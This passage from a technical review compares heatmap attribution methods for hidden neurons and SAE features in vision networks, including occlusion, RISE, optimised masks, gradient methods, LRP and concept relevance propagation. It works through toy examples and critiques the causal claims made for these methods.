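*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single group, the one in which everything else is visible. This is why occlusion fails on neuron b, where x1 matters only in groups without x2. The opposite extreme is to show one part alone and cover the rest of the image. This works for b, where each part scores 1, but fails for a, where each scores 0. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*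 that existing methods use each of these extremes.

The number of groups doubles with every added part, so an image cut into a 7×7 grid has 2⁴⁹ of them, about 563 trillion. Researchers therefore test only a sample. One hundred random orders of the 49 squares take about 4,800 runs. In the toy example, where each credit is either 0 or 1, one hundred random orders would give x1's score a standard error of about 0.05. The methods that Han and colleagues applied to SAE features in CLIP include KernelSHAP, which also approximates Shapley values from a sample of groups, so the approach is practical for hidden units.

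### Random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once. It draws a random 7×7 grid in which each cell is kept with probability one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and darkens the image wherever the mask is low. After N such masks, the score of pixel u is

S(u) ≈ [1/(N × E[M])] × Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(u),

where Mᵢ(u) is the value of mask i at that pixel, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image and E[M] is the average mask value. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier, VGG16, and 8,000 for a ResNet-50. Masking single pixels independently would need many more, and tiny scattered changes can also disturb a network in ways that have little to do with the picture's content.

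*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, this score is the average output over the masks that keep the pixel. An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't score zero. In the toy example, with each part kept half the time, x3 scores 0.25 for neuron a, because a quarter of the masks that keep x3 also keep both x1 and x2. Subtracting the average activation over all masks brings an irrelevant pixel's score to zero.

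| Method | Neuron a: x1, x2, x3 | Neuron b: x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover one part | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Show one part alone | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| RISE | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75 |
| RISE minus its average | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 |

Shapley values and RISE with its average subtracted find the right parts for both neurons, but they give the two neurons identical maps, even though one neuron needs both parts and either part is enough for the other. A researcher can tell the neurons apart by combining a map made by covering one part at a time with a map made by showing one part alone. These two maps also take little compute, so it makes sense to draw them beside a Shapley map.

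Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on class probabilities and on words in captions. The formula works for any single-number output, but a hidden neuron may be inactive on most masked images. If it fires only when six particular cells of the grid are all visible, about one mask in 64 leaves them all visible, and 8,000 masks yield only about 125 runs in which the neuron fires. Petsiuk and colleagues also report noisy maps when objects vary in size, because the average is estimated from a limited sample.

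### Optimised masks

Another approach is to search for the smallest region that, when covered, stops the neuron from activating. Zhou and colleagues used an early version of the opposite search, for the smallest part of an image that a network still classified correctly. They removed one segment at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class score least. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures.

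Fong and Vedaldi replaced this step-by-step removal with a mask m that has a value from 0 (covered) to 1 (kept) at each pixel. With f(x, m) for the activation on the masked image, the deletion mask minimises

λ Σ(1 − m) + f(x, m),

where the sum runs over pixels and λ sets the price of covering them. The preservation mask minimises λ Σm − f(x, m), so it keeps as little as possible while holding the activation up. They found each mask in 300 steps, each of which needs a run through the network and a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each mask value.

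The resulting mask can be arbitrary when covering any of several regions would work. For neuron a, covering x1, covering x2 or covering half of each silences the neuron with the same amount of covering, so which mask the search finds depends only on where it starts. A preservation mask for a must keep both parts, whereas one for b needs to keep only one of them.

The penalty λ for each part kept also affects the result. With λ = 0.4, the penalty for keeping both parts for neuron a is 0.8, less than the gain of 1, so the preservation mask keeps them. With λ = 0.6, the penalty is 1.2, and the best mask keeps nothing. If λ stays fixed across activation intervals, weaker activations alone will tend to make the preservation masks emptier. Dividing by the activation on the original image prevents this.

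Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this trade-off by fixing the mask's area. For each of six areas between 5% and 80% of the image, they searched for the mask that kept the output highest, then took the smallest area at which the output reached a chosen level. This takes 1,600 steps per area, or 9,600 per image. They define the method for hidden activations as well as class scores, though their main comparisons of maps use class scores. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) keeps the fixed area but uses a small network to compute the mask from pixel coordinates.

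An unconstrained search can also find masks that exploit quirks of the network. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another introduced sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such results by making the masks coarse and smooth and shifting them slightly at each step, so that a mask had to work in more than one position.

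### What to put in place of the covered part

All these methods replace part of the image, and the replacement itself affects the neuron's activation. A grey square removes an object but adds edges and corners that an edge detector will respond to. Random pixels add fine texture. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) avoids a hard border by using soft-edged spots that fade to the local average brightness.

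Blurring removes detail but leaves colour and rough shape, so blurring a lawn may barely change the activation of a neuron that responds to green. In the toy example, a blur that left each part at half strength would give drops of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 at A instead of 1, 1 and 0. Inpainting, which fills the gap to match its surroundings, produces the most natural picture but may paint the missing object back in. If it replaces a car's wheel with another wheel, the activation doesn't change and the wheel looks irrelevant.

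Blücher and colleagues covered random regions of images and tracked the probability of the original class. They compared five fillings: the dataset's average colour, content from a random training image, a colour from the image itself, simple inpainting, and inpainting by a diffusion model (an image generator). The choice of filling changed the result most, with an average spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the regions' shape. Training also mattered. Of two ResNet-50s, the one trained with heavily altered images was still confident of the right class when plain patches hid much of the picture.

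A network without such training may treat the covering as part of the image's content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16×16 patches and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", even when the patches hid unimportant regions. They also drew heatmaps with LIME, a method that covers random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. When they repeated this with eight fill colours, the regions ranked most important for the ResNet agreed little more across colours than randomly chosen regions would.

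Vision transformers can avoid a filling because they can process an image with some patch tokens missing. When Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens, the transformer usually kept its prediction or chose a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast with a ResNet-50 on example images. The benefit comes from dropping the tokens, because transformers can also go wrong when patches are blacked out instead. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a transformer that switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of a brain scan and leave the tumour visible.

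If a hidden neuron's activation is read at a single patch token, dropping that token removes the activation itself, so the token gets a high score whatever its patch shows. The researcher has to keep that token or read the neuron at the class token instead.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying the class outputs by a fitted matrix and adding constants. This wouldn't improve a single neuron's map, because with only one number to correct, it would multiply every drop by the same factor and leave the order of the regions unchanged.

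These results concern class outputs, and coverings may disturb hidden neurons more in some layers than in others. A first-layer neuron is affected by the border of a cover only if the border passes within a few pixels of the neuron's position, whereas a last-layer neuron may respond to the whole altered picture. A researcher can check how the covering affects a particular neuron's map by drawing it with at least two quite different fillings, such as grey and blur. Regions that score highly with each filling are less likely to be products of the covering.

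### Insertion and deletion tests

Covering parts of the image can also test a heatmap made by any method. In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels or patches in order of their score, highest first, and records the activation after each step. If the regions that matter have the highest scores, the activation falls quickly and the area under the activation curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a fast rise and a large area. Dividing each curve by the activation on the original image before averaging over images helps keep those with the strongest activations from dominating the average.

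Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed the two tests under these names, removed pixels by setting them to a constant but inserted them into a blurred copy. Blurring a small region doesn't remove much, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surrounding pixels. Restoring regions on a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch on grey may look like a balloon.

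The toy neurons show why both tests are useful. The table gives the area under the curve, from 0 to 1, for a correct order of the parts and for one that puts the irrelevant x3 ahead of x2.

| Test | Correct order: x1, x2, x3 | Wrong order: x1, x3, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron a, deletion (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Neuron a, insertion (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Neuron b, deletion (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
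| Neuron b, insertion (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Deletion doesn't detect the mistake for neuron a, because a becomes inactive as soon as x1 is removed, and insertion doesn't detect it for neuron b, because b is fully active as soon as x1 is added.

Han and colleagues ran insertion tests on hidden units, restoring patches to a blank image and tracking the activation of an SAE feature. In a transformer, the test can also remove patches without filling them in. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this with breast scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, blocking the network's attention to the removed patches in steps of 5%. They compared this with black, white and minimum-brightness fillings, and found that the best heatmap method depended on how the patches were removed.

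## Heatmaps from gradients and relevance propagation

Occlusion requires running the network hundreds or thousands of times per image. Gradient methods instead work from the neuron back to the pixels, and as Bau explains, they can score the whole image in one or a few backward passes. Researchers designed nearly all of these methods for class scores, but they work on any single number the network computes, so f(x) can again stand for a hidden neuron's activation on image x.

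The choice of that number determines where the backward pass starts. If the activation value is the maximum over positions, the pass starts at the position with the highest activation, and the map covers only the response there. If it is the mean, the pass starts at every position with equal weight. For the collie in the corner, the two maps differ only in strength, because the neuron fires at one position. For the fur rug, the maximum gives a map for one patch of fur, while the mean gives a map for the whole rug.

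### Gradient and gradient times input

The gradient score of pixel i is the rate at which the activation changes when that pixel changes slightly:

gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

The toy neuron a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) has the gradient (1, 1, 0) on input A, where x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0.5. Lowering x1 or x2 by 0.1 lowers the activation by 0.1, and x3 has no effect.

A gradient measures sensitivity, so it can be large for a part that is barely present. Gradient times input multiplies it by the amount present:

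score(i) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

At A this also gives (1, 1, 0). The scores add up to 2, although the activation is 1, because they leave out the bias of −1. The same happens in larger ReLU networks. As long as the same ReLUs stay on, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant that comes from the biases. Gradient times input gives the linear part exactly and leaves out the constant.

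A colour image has three values per pixel, which the researcher has to combine into one. Summing them keeps the sign and the total, both of which are lost by taking absolute values. Raw gradients are also noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

### Deconvnet and guided backpropagation

These two methods change how the signal passes back through each ReLU. Let z be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and r the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass.

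| Method | Signal passed down | Example: z = (2, −1, 3), r = (−1, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | r where z > 0, otherwise 0 | (−1, 0, 5) |
| Deconvnet | r where r > 0, otherwise 0 | (0, 4, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | r where both are positive, otherwise 0 | (0, 0, 5) |

The ordinary gradient blocks the signal at units that were off, since a small change there has no effect. The deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in the same paper as the sliding grey square, blocks negative signals and ignores whether the unit was on, so it can send credit through a unit that contributed nothing, like the second one in the example. Guided backpropagation, a 2014 method by Springenberg and others, blocks the signal in both cases, when the unit was off and when the signal is negative.

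To use either method on a hidden neuron, a researcher starts the backward pass with a 1 at that neuron and zeros elsewhere. The pictures are sharp, but they show only paths along which every step was excitatory, and the scores don't add up to the activation. A more serious problem with guided backpropagation is that its pictures may not depend on the trained weights at all.

### Grad-CAM for a hidden neuron

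Grad-CAM makes its map from the channels of a convolutional layer instead of from pixels. With h for that layer's activations and N for its number of positions, the version for a neuron in a later layer is

αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂f/∂hₖ(p), map(p) = max(0, Σ αₖ hₖ(p)),

where the first sum runs over positions p and the second over channels k. Each channel gets one weight, its average gradient, and the map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values removed. Bau points out that the averaging has no simple theoretical justification and that the case for it is that it works well in practice.

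That practice concerns class scores, which usually depend on every position in the last layer. A hidden neuron's maximum depends only on positions in its receptive field, so averaging the gradients can put heat outside that field. Suppose a wheel channel has the values 5, 0, 0 and 5 at four positions, and the neuron takes input from the first two with weight 1. The gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their average α is 0.5 and the map is 2.5, 0, 0, 2.5. The right wheel gets as much heat as the left one, although the neuron takes no input from it.

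Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position, without averaging, gives 5, 0, 0 and 5 × 0 = 0, which is correct. LayerCAM, a later variant, also weights each position separately but keeps only positive gradients. Applying Grad-CAM to the neuron's own layer doesn't help either, because only the neuron's own channel then has a nonzero gradient, and the result is its activation map multiplied by a constant.

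### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follow the activation along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of zero, the path to input A passes through the points (α, α, 0.5α), where the pre-activation is 2α − 1. In the first half of the path, the pre-activation rises from −1 to 0, so the neuron's output and gradient are both zero. In the second half, the gradient is (1, 1, 0). The average gradient over the whole path is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0).

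Each small step along the path changes the activation by the sum, over pixels, of the gradient times that pixel's change. A pixel's integrated gradients score is the sum of its own terms over all the steps, so these scores add up to the total change in activation, f(x) − f(x′) = 1 − 0 = 1. Gradient times input uses the gradient at the end for the entire path, including the first half, where the activation doesn't change, so its scores add up to 2.

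The scores add up to the neuron's activation only if that activation is zero on the baseline. If the activation is 0.3 on a black baseline image and 1 on the photograph, the scores add up to 0.7. The map also depends on the choice of baseline, which is a separate problem.

A program approximates the integral with an average over a few points. With five points at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the toy neuron is on at only two of them, so x1 and x2 get 0.4 each and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. Comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) is a quick way to check whether there are enough points. It can't detect credit given to the wrong pixels, since any division of 1 among the three parts would pass.

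### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with an amount of relevance equal to the neuron's activation and divides it among the units below, layer by layer. Let aᵢ be the activation of a lower unit i, wᵢⱼ its weight to unit j, zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ its contribution, and zⱼ the sum of all contributions to j. The basic rule sends unit i the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

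and unit i's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above. For the toy neuron on input A, the contributions are 1, 1 and 0, the bias contributes −1 and zⱼ is 1. The relevance is (1, 1, 0), and another −1 goes to the bias.

These LRP scores are the same as those from gradient times input. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) show in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the two methods agree on any network of ReLU and max-pooling units. LRP's scores therefore add up to the neuron's activation only if the biases' share is included, and a heatmap can't show that share.

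A common variant, the z+ rule, divides relevance among the positive contributions only. At A it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same as integrated gradients. The agreement breaks down when something inhibits the neuron. Take a second neuron,

d = max(0, x1 + x2 − x3),

which has an activation of 1.5 at A, and let each part's strength pass through a ReLU of its own first.

| Method | Neuron a (activation 1) | Sum | Neuron d (activation 1.5) | Sum |
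|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, −0.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, −0.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.5 |

Only the scores from integrated gradients and the z+ rule add up to the activation for both neurons, and the z+ rule achieves this by leaving out the inhibition. Other rules assign one fixed multiple of the relevance to the excitatory contributions and another to the inhibitory ones. With multiples of 2 and −1, neuron d's scores are 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. These still add up to 1.5, but they overstate x3's inhibition by a factor of three.

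The basic rule also divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero when contributions cancel. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 in tests on VGG-16 class scores, the basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, and the other rules' maps changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose hidden values can be negative, the basic rule no longer equals gradient times input, and the z+ rule loses part of the output. The right rule therefore depends on the network, and a caption that says only "LRP" doesn't give enough information to reproduce the map.

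### AttnLRP

Attention needs a rule of its own because it multiplies two quantities that both come from the image. If Aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is the value that token carries, attention outputs o = Σ Aᵢvᵢ. AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors:

R(vᵢ) = R(Aᵢ) = ½ × (Aᵢvᵢ / o) × R(o).

The attention weights come from scores uᵢ through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax with a linear approximation:

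R(uᵢ) = uᵢ × [R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σ R(Aₖ)].

For example, suppose attention puts weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two tokens that both carry the value 4. The output is 4, and with R(o) = 4 the values get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5, as do the weights. Both attention scores then get zero, which makes sense because dividing attention differently between two equal values wouldn't change the output. But half the relevance is lost at this step, so AttnLRP maps don't in general add up to the activation either.

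### What drives a neuron and what it passes on

All the maps so far concern the path from the image to the neuron, but the neuron's effect on the output depends on the path from the neuron onwards. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. A unit's contribution to the output depends on both its receptive field, which is what it responds to, and its projective field, which is what it affects.

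Conductance measures this contribution by restricting integrated gradients to the part that flows through one neuron. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a neuron y for pixel i and class score F as

Condᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

If the class score is F = −2a, the toy neuron's conductance at A is (−1, −1, 0), whereas its own integrated gradients are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Both maps highlight the same two parts, but the conductance is negative because those parts lower the class score by activating the neuron. If the class score didn't depend on the neuron, the conductance map would be blank, however strongly the neuron fired.

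Summing over pixels gives the neuron's total conductance, and the totals for all neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that a neuron's total equals integrated gradients applied to that neuron. The sum over pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the neuron's value y changes along the path. A program can therefore record y at each step and multiply each change by ∂F/∂y, without computing gradients back to the pixels. This takes little enough computation to rank thousands of neurons before drawing any maps.

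Simpler measures can be misleading. The usual example is a neuron whose effect has levelled off. Let y = 2x and F = min(y, 1), with x = 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print a maximum here but describe a minimum.) The gradient of F with respect to y is zero here, so gradient times activation gives y no importance, although the output would be 0 if y were 0. Conductance assigns y the full value of 1 because it includes the first half of the path, where F was still rising.

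Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measures on an Inception network with 5,484 filters, using 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they switched off the ten filters that a measure ranked highest, one at a time, and compared the resulting drops in the class score with the measure's values.

| Measure | Correlation with the drop in class score | Accuracy with 5 chosen filters | Accuracy with 20 chosen filters |
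|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |

Internal influence averages ∂F/∂y along the path but does not include how much the neuron changes. The accuracy columns come from a separate test, in which small classifiers had to tell five classes apart using only the filters each measure selected.

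Gradient times activation best predicted the effect of removing a filter. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours this method, since removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. Conductance did better when the filters had to be useful across a whole class. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction, and only three photographs needed more than ten.

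The correlation of 0.07 for activation is the most important figure for anyone who samples images by activation. It is compatible with the finding that a neuron's average impact rises with its activation, because that finding compares one neuron across images, while the correlation compares only the top ten filters within each image. A strongly active filter isn't necessarily an important one, but a filter may still matter more on the images where it is more active than usual.

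### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation applies the same idea to LRP. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from a class score and propagate relevance down to the layer that contains the neuron. There they set the relevance of every other channel to zero and continue down to the pixels. The rule at that layer becomes

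Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ,

where δⱼ is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for all others. The resulting map shows which pixels affected the class through that channel. A researcher who wants only the causes of the neuron's activation can leave out the upper part and start with the activation itself.

The two starting points often give different maps, because later layers may use a channel at one position but not at another. In the last layer of a ResNet, however, each channel's average goes straight into a linear classifier. Under the basic rule, the class map for such a channel is the map of the neuron's mean activation multiplied by the class weight, so the two maps can differ only in strength and sign.

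Achtibat and colleagues compare four channels of a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. The channels have partly similar activation maps on the same photograph, but their relevance depends on the class. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons have positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts has negative relevance, and the fourth has none. For "laptop", the signs are almost reversed, and the fourth channel matters for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who saw only the activation maps might have concluded that the four channels were redundant.

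### Choosing images by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues also use relevance to select images. They rank images by the sum or maximum of a channel's relevance for a class, rather than of its activations, and call this relevance maximisation. Suppose a neuron's activations on three images are 9, 6 and 3, and one unit of activation changes the class score by 0.1, −1 and 2 respectively. Multiplying these gives relevances of 0.9, −6 and 6, so the image with the weakest activation ranks first.

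The images that most strongly activated one VGG-16 channel suggested that it detected white strokes. In the images where its relevance was highest, the strokes formed written characters. The characters were watermarks on photographs of safes, and the network used them as evidence for the class "safe". The channel also had high relevance in images from other classes, which showed watermarks on whistles, mops, screws and can openers, but also the whiskers of a puma and the threads of a spider's web. Setting the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark region to zero, one after another, showed that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't decisive.

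This method addresses the case where a neuron's activation tracks the content of an image but not the neuron's effect. Its intervals are ranges of relevance instead of activation. Relevance near zero can mean that the neuron is inactive, or that it activates strongly but later layers don't use its activation. A negative interval contains images where the neuron counts against the class. The researcher must also specify the class. For a last-layer channel and one fixed class, gradient times activation ranks images in the same order as mean activation or in reverse, so selecting by relevance adds nothing new. The ranking can change, even in the last layer, if relevance is computed for each image's own predicted class.

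The selection is only as reliable as the relevance scores. If LRP overestimates a channel's relevance on some kind of image, those images will fill the top row, and their heatmaps will come from the same faulty calculation. Switching the channel off on the selected images is an independent check.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether non-experts could tell if a black border around an image had influenced a classifier, with 25 people for each type of explanation. With concept relevance propagation, people correctly recognised an influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled one out 72.6% of the time. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Yet the people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident. Only the concept relevance propagation group saw example images as well as heatmaps, so we can't tell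 from this study which of the two helped.

Researchers in other fields have adopted the method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) draws maps for the last-layer neurons that together carry 90% of the relevance in game-playing agents. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses maps through single units of a network that takes DNA as input, and compares the same unit's map across cell types.

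### Contribution decomposition

Single channels rarely act alone, so Melander and colleagues look for groups that contribute together. Their method, CODEC, has four steps:

1. Choose a number to explain, normally the highest class score on each image.
2. Use integrated gradients with ten steps to compute every hidden unit's contribution to it, and add up the contributions within each channel.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the channel contributions from many images. Each of its components, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.
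4. Draw a map of the pixels that affect the output through the channels of one mode.

The autoencoder has the same form as the SAEs described earlier, but its input is the channels' contributions rather than their activations. Unlike activations after a ReLU, contributions can be negative, so a channel that fires strongly on a picture of a panda may be lowering the score for "panda".

In ResNet-50, tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This link weakened with depth, so channels in later layers were more likely to change the score in only one direction. Modes found from contributions matched ImageNet classes better than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers.

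For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues then removed the 2% of channels with the largest weights in the two best-matching modes. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while other classes barely changed. Across classes, abolishing recognition of the target class took fewer removals when channels were chosen using contribution modes rather than activation modes. The method also beat activations on a vision transformer, but removals worked less well there than in convolutional networks. Melander and colleagues treated the transformer's tokens as positions, and say a better way of combining them may exist.

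The pixel maps have less support. For the channels in a mode, the score of pixel i is

Cᵢ = xᵢ × Σ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the selected channels and their positions. In one middle layer, two modes linked to "violin" picked out shiny wood and hands, including on photographs from other classes. These are examples, without a test of the maps' faithfulness. The paper states that the pixel scores add up to the mode's contribution, but in a network with biases they need not. For the toy neuron with F = a, they add up to 2 while the contribution is 1.

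### Causal Feature Explanation

Causal Feature Explanation, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies attribution directly to SAE features. They trained one SAE for each layer of the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 million patches from ImageNet. To explain a feature on an image, they start with its activation at one token and pass relevance back through the SAE's encoder to that token's vector. They then use AttnLRP to propagate the relevance back through the transformer to the image patches. Integrated gradients, plain gradients or KernelSHAP can replace AttnLRP.

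Their main example is a feature they name "Despair". In one image, it is most active at a token on the floor in the background, where nothing suggests despair, but the attribution map highlights spilled pills. From maps like this, Han and colleagues conclude that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths, judging by its active patches, but its maps suggested a roaring face, including the eyes and nose.

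To estimate how common such mismatches are, they checked the first 100 features in each layer and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the attribution map. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and all of the early ones were features of the class token, which has no position to match. Layer 22 had the highest share of flagged features, about 14%.

The figure is rough. Han and colleagues judged the mismatches by eye and call the procedure inherently subjective. Even if every judgement were correct, 14 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 8% to 22%. The sample also wasn't random. They used Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first features have to reconstruct the input on their own and so tend to be more general than later ones. A feature counts as a mismatch when two maps disagree, so an error in the attribution map would also raise the count.

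The insertion test by Han and colleagues supports the attribution maps more directly. Restoring patches in attribution order recovered the feature's activation faster than restoring the most active patches first, and AttnLRP did best among the attribution methods. The gain was modest for features that fire at the location of their cause. The test provides evidence about hidden units, which most heatmap studies lack. However, the activation ranking used for comparison was never meant to find causes. The experiments also include no deletion test to support the abstract's claim that the method is better at suppressing activations.

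### The 2026 extension

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) renames the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, keeping its initials, and adds examples. A layer-22 feature fires at seemingly arbitrary places, but its heatmaps highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, which suggests the concept "three". The method can also explain class-token features, which have no activation map. The heatmaps for one such feature consistently cover green areas. AttnLRP again ranks first in the insertion test, with integrated gradients close behind.

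AttnLRP gives each patch a list of scores, one per coordinate of its vector. The extension mentions that Kim and colleagues combine these scores by taking the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares), which affects how to read the maps. To illustrate why such choices matter, they compare a source with scores 1 and −1 to one with scores 0.4 and 0.4. The second has the larger sum (0.8 against 0), but the first has the greater length (about 1.41 against 0.57). Taking the length also discards the sign, and the values in the map no longer sum to any particular quantity.

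For convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues use a different method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition. It treats all the channels at one position as a single vector v and gives each source a share according to how well its contribution u aligns with v:

share = (u · v) / (v · v).

If v is (3, 4) and two sources contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. The shares always add up to 1. But they are shares of the whole vector, so every neuron at that position gets the same map, and the method can't show what a single neuron responds to.

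Most of the extension's quantitative results are for heatmaps of class scores on 752 ImageNet images. One measure, fidelity, is the correlation between the total heatmap score of 200 random pixels and the drop in the class score when those pixels are set to zero.

| Method | Fidelity, VGG16 | Fidelity, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.022 | 0.022 |
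| Gradient times input | −0.013 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.098 | 0.012 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.175 | 0.128 |
| Sharing Ratio Decomposition, best version | 0.206 | 0.142 |

All the correlations are low. Integrated gradients do no better than chance, even though their scores add up to the correct total by construction. This confirms that a correct total does not guarantee that a heatmap highlights the right pixels. The test may also favour coarse maps, since it blacks out scattered pixels rather than recognisable parts of the image.

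Integrated gradients did much better between hidden layers. Kim and colleagues described each layer of a ResNet50 by a set of concept directions and asked which directions in one layer produced a given direction in a later one. They removed or restored the earlier directions in order of importance on 100 images, and integrated gradients gave the steepest fall and the fastest rise of the methods compared. Because the test traced directions to earlier hidden directions, rather than single neurons to pixels, it supports using integrated gradients to trace a neuron to an earlier layer more than to draw its heatmap.

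### Whether these maps are causal

One reason to call attribution "causal" is that it uses the network's computation on the image. A nonzero gradient means that a small change to the pixel would change the activation, so it can't be an accident of the dataset, as a co-occurrence between pills and high activations could be.

But people who read that spilled pills cause a feature to fire expect the feature to stop firing, or at least weaken, when the pills are removed. Removing the pills is a large change, and a gradient describes the effects of small ones. For the neuron b = max(x1, x2) with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, integrated gradients from zero give all the credit to x1, because x1 is larger all along the path. Yet removing x1 lowers the activation by only 0.1, and adding x2 alone to the zero baseline raises it to 0.9, so the map is wrong about both interventions even though it is correct by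 its own definition.

Interventions can justify causal claims only about what they changed. The removals by Melander and colleagues justify a claim about how groups of channels affect class accuracy, but not one about pixels. The insertion tests by Han and colleagues show that, on average, inserting the patches AttnLRP ranks highest into a blank image does more to produce the activation than inserting the patches where the feature fires. They don't establish that any particular patch is necessary. Kim and colleagues describe insertion as a proxy for sufficiency, and state that their framework offers plausible explanations and doesn't claim "formal causal identification". That description is fairer than the 2025 title, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*.

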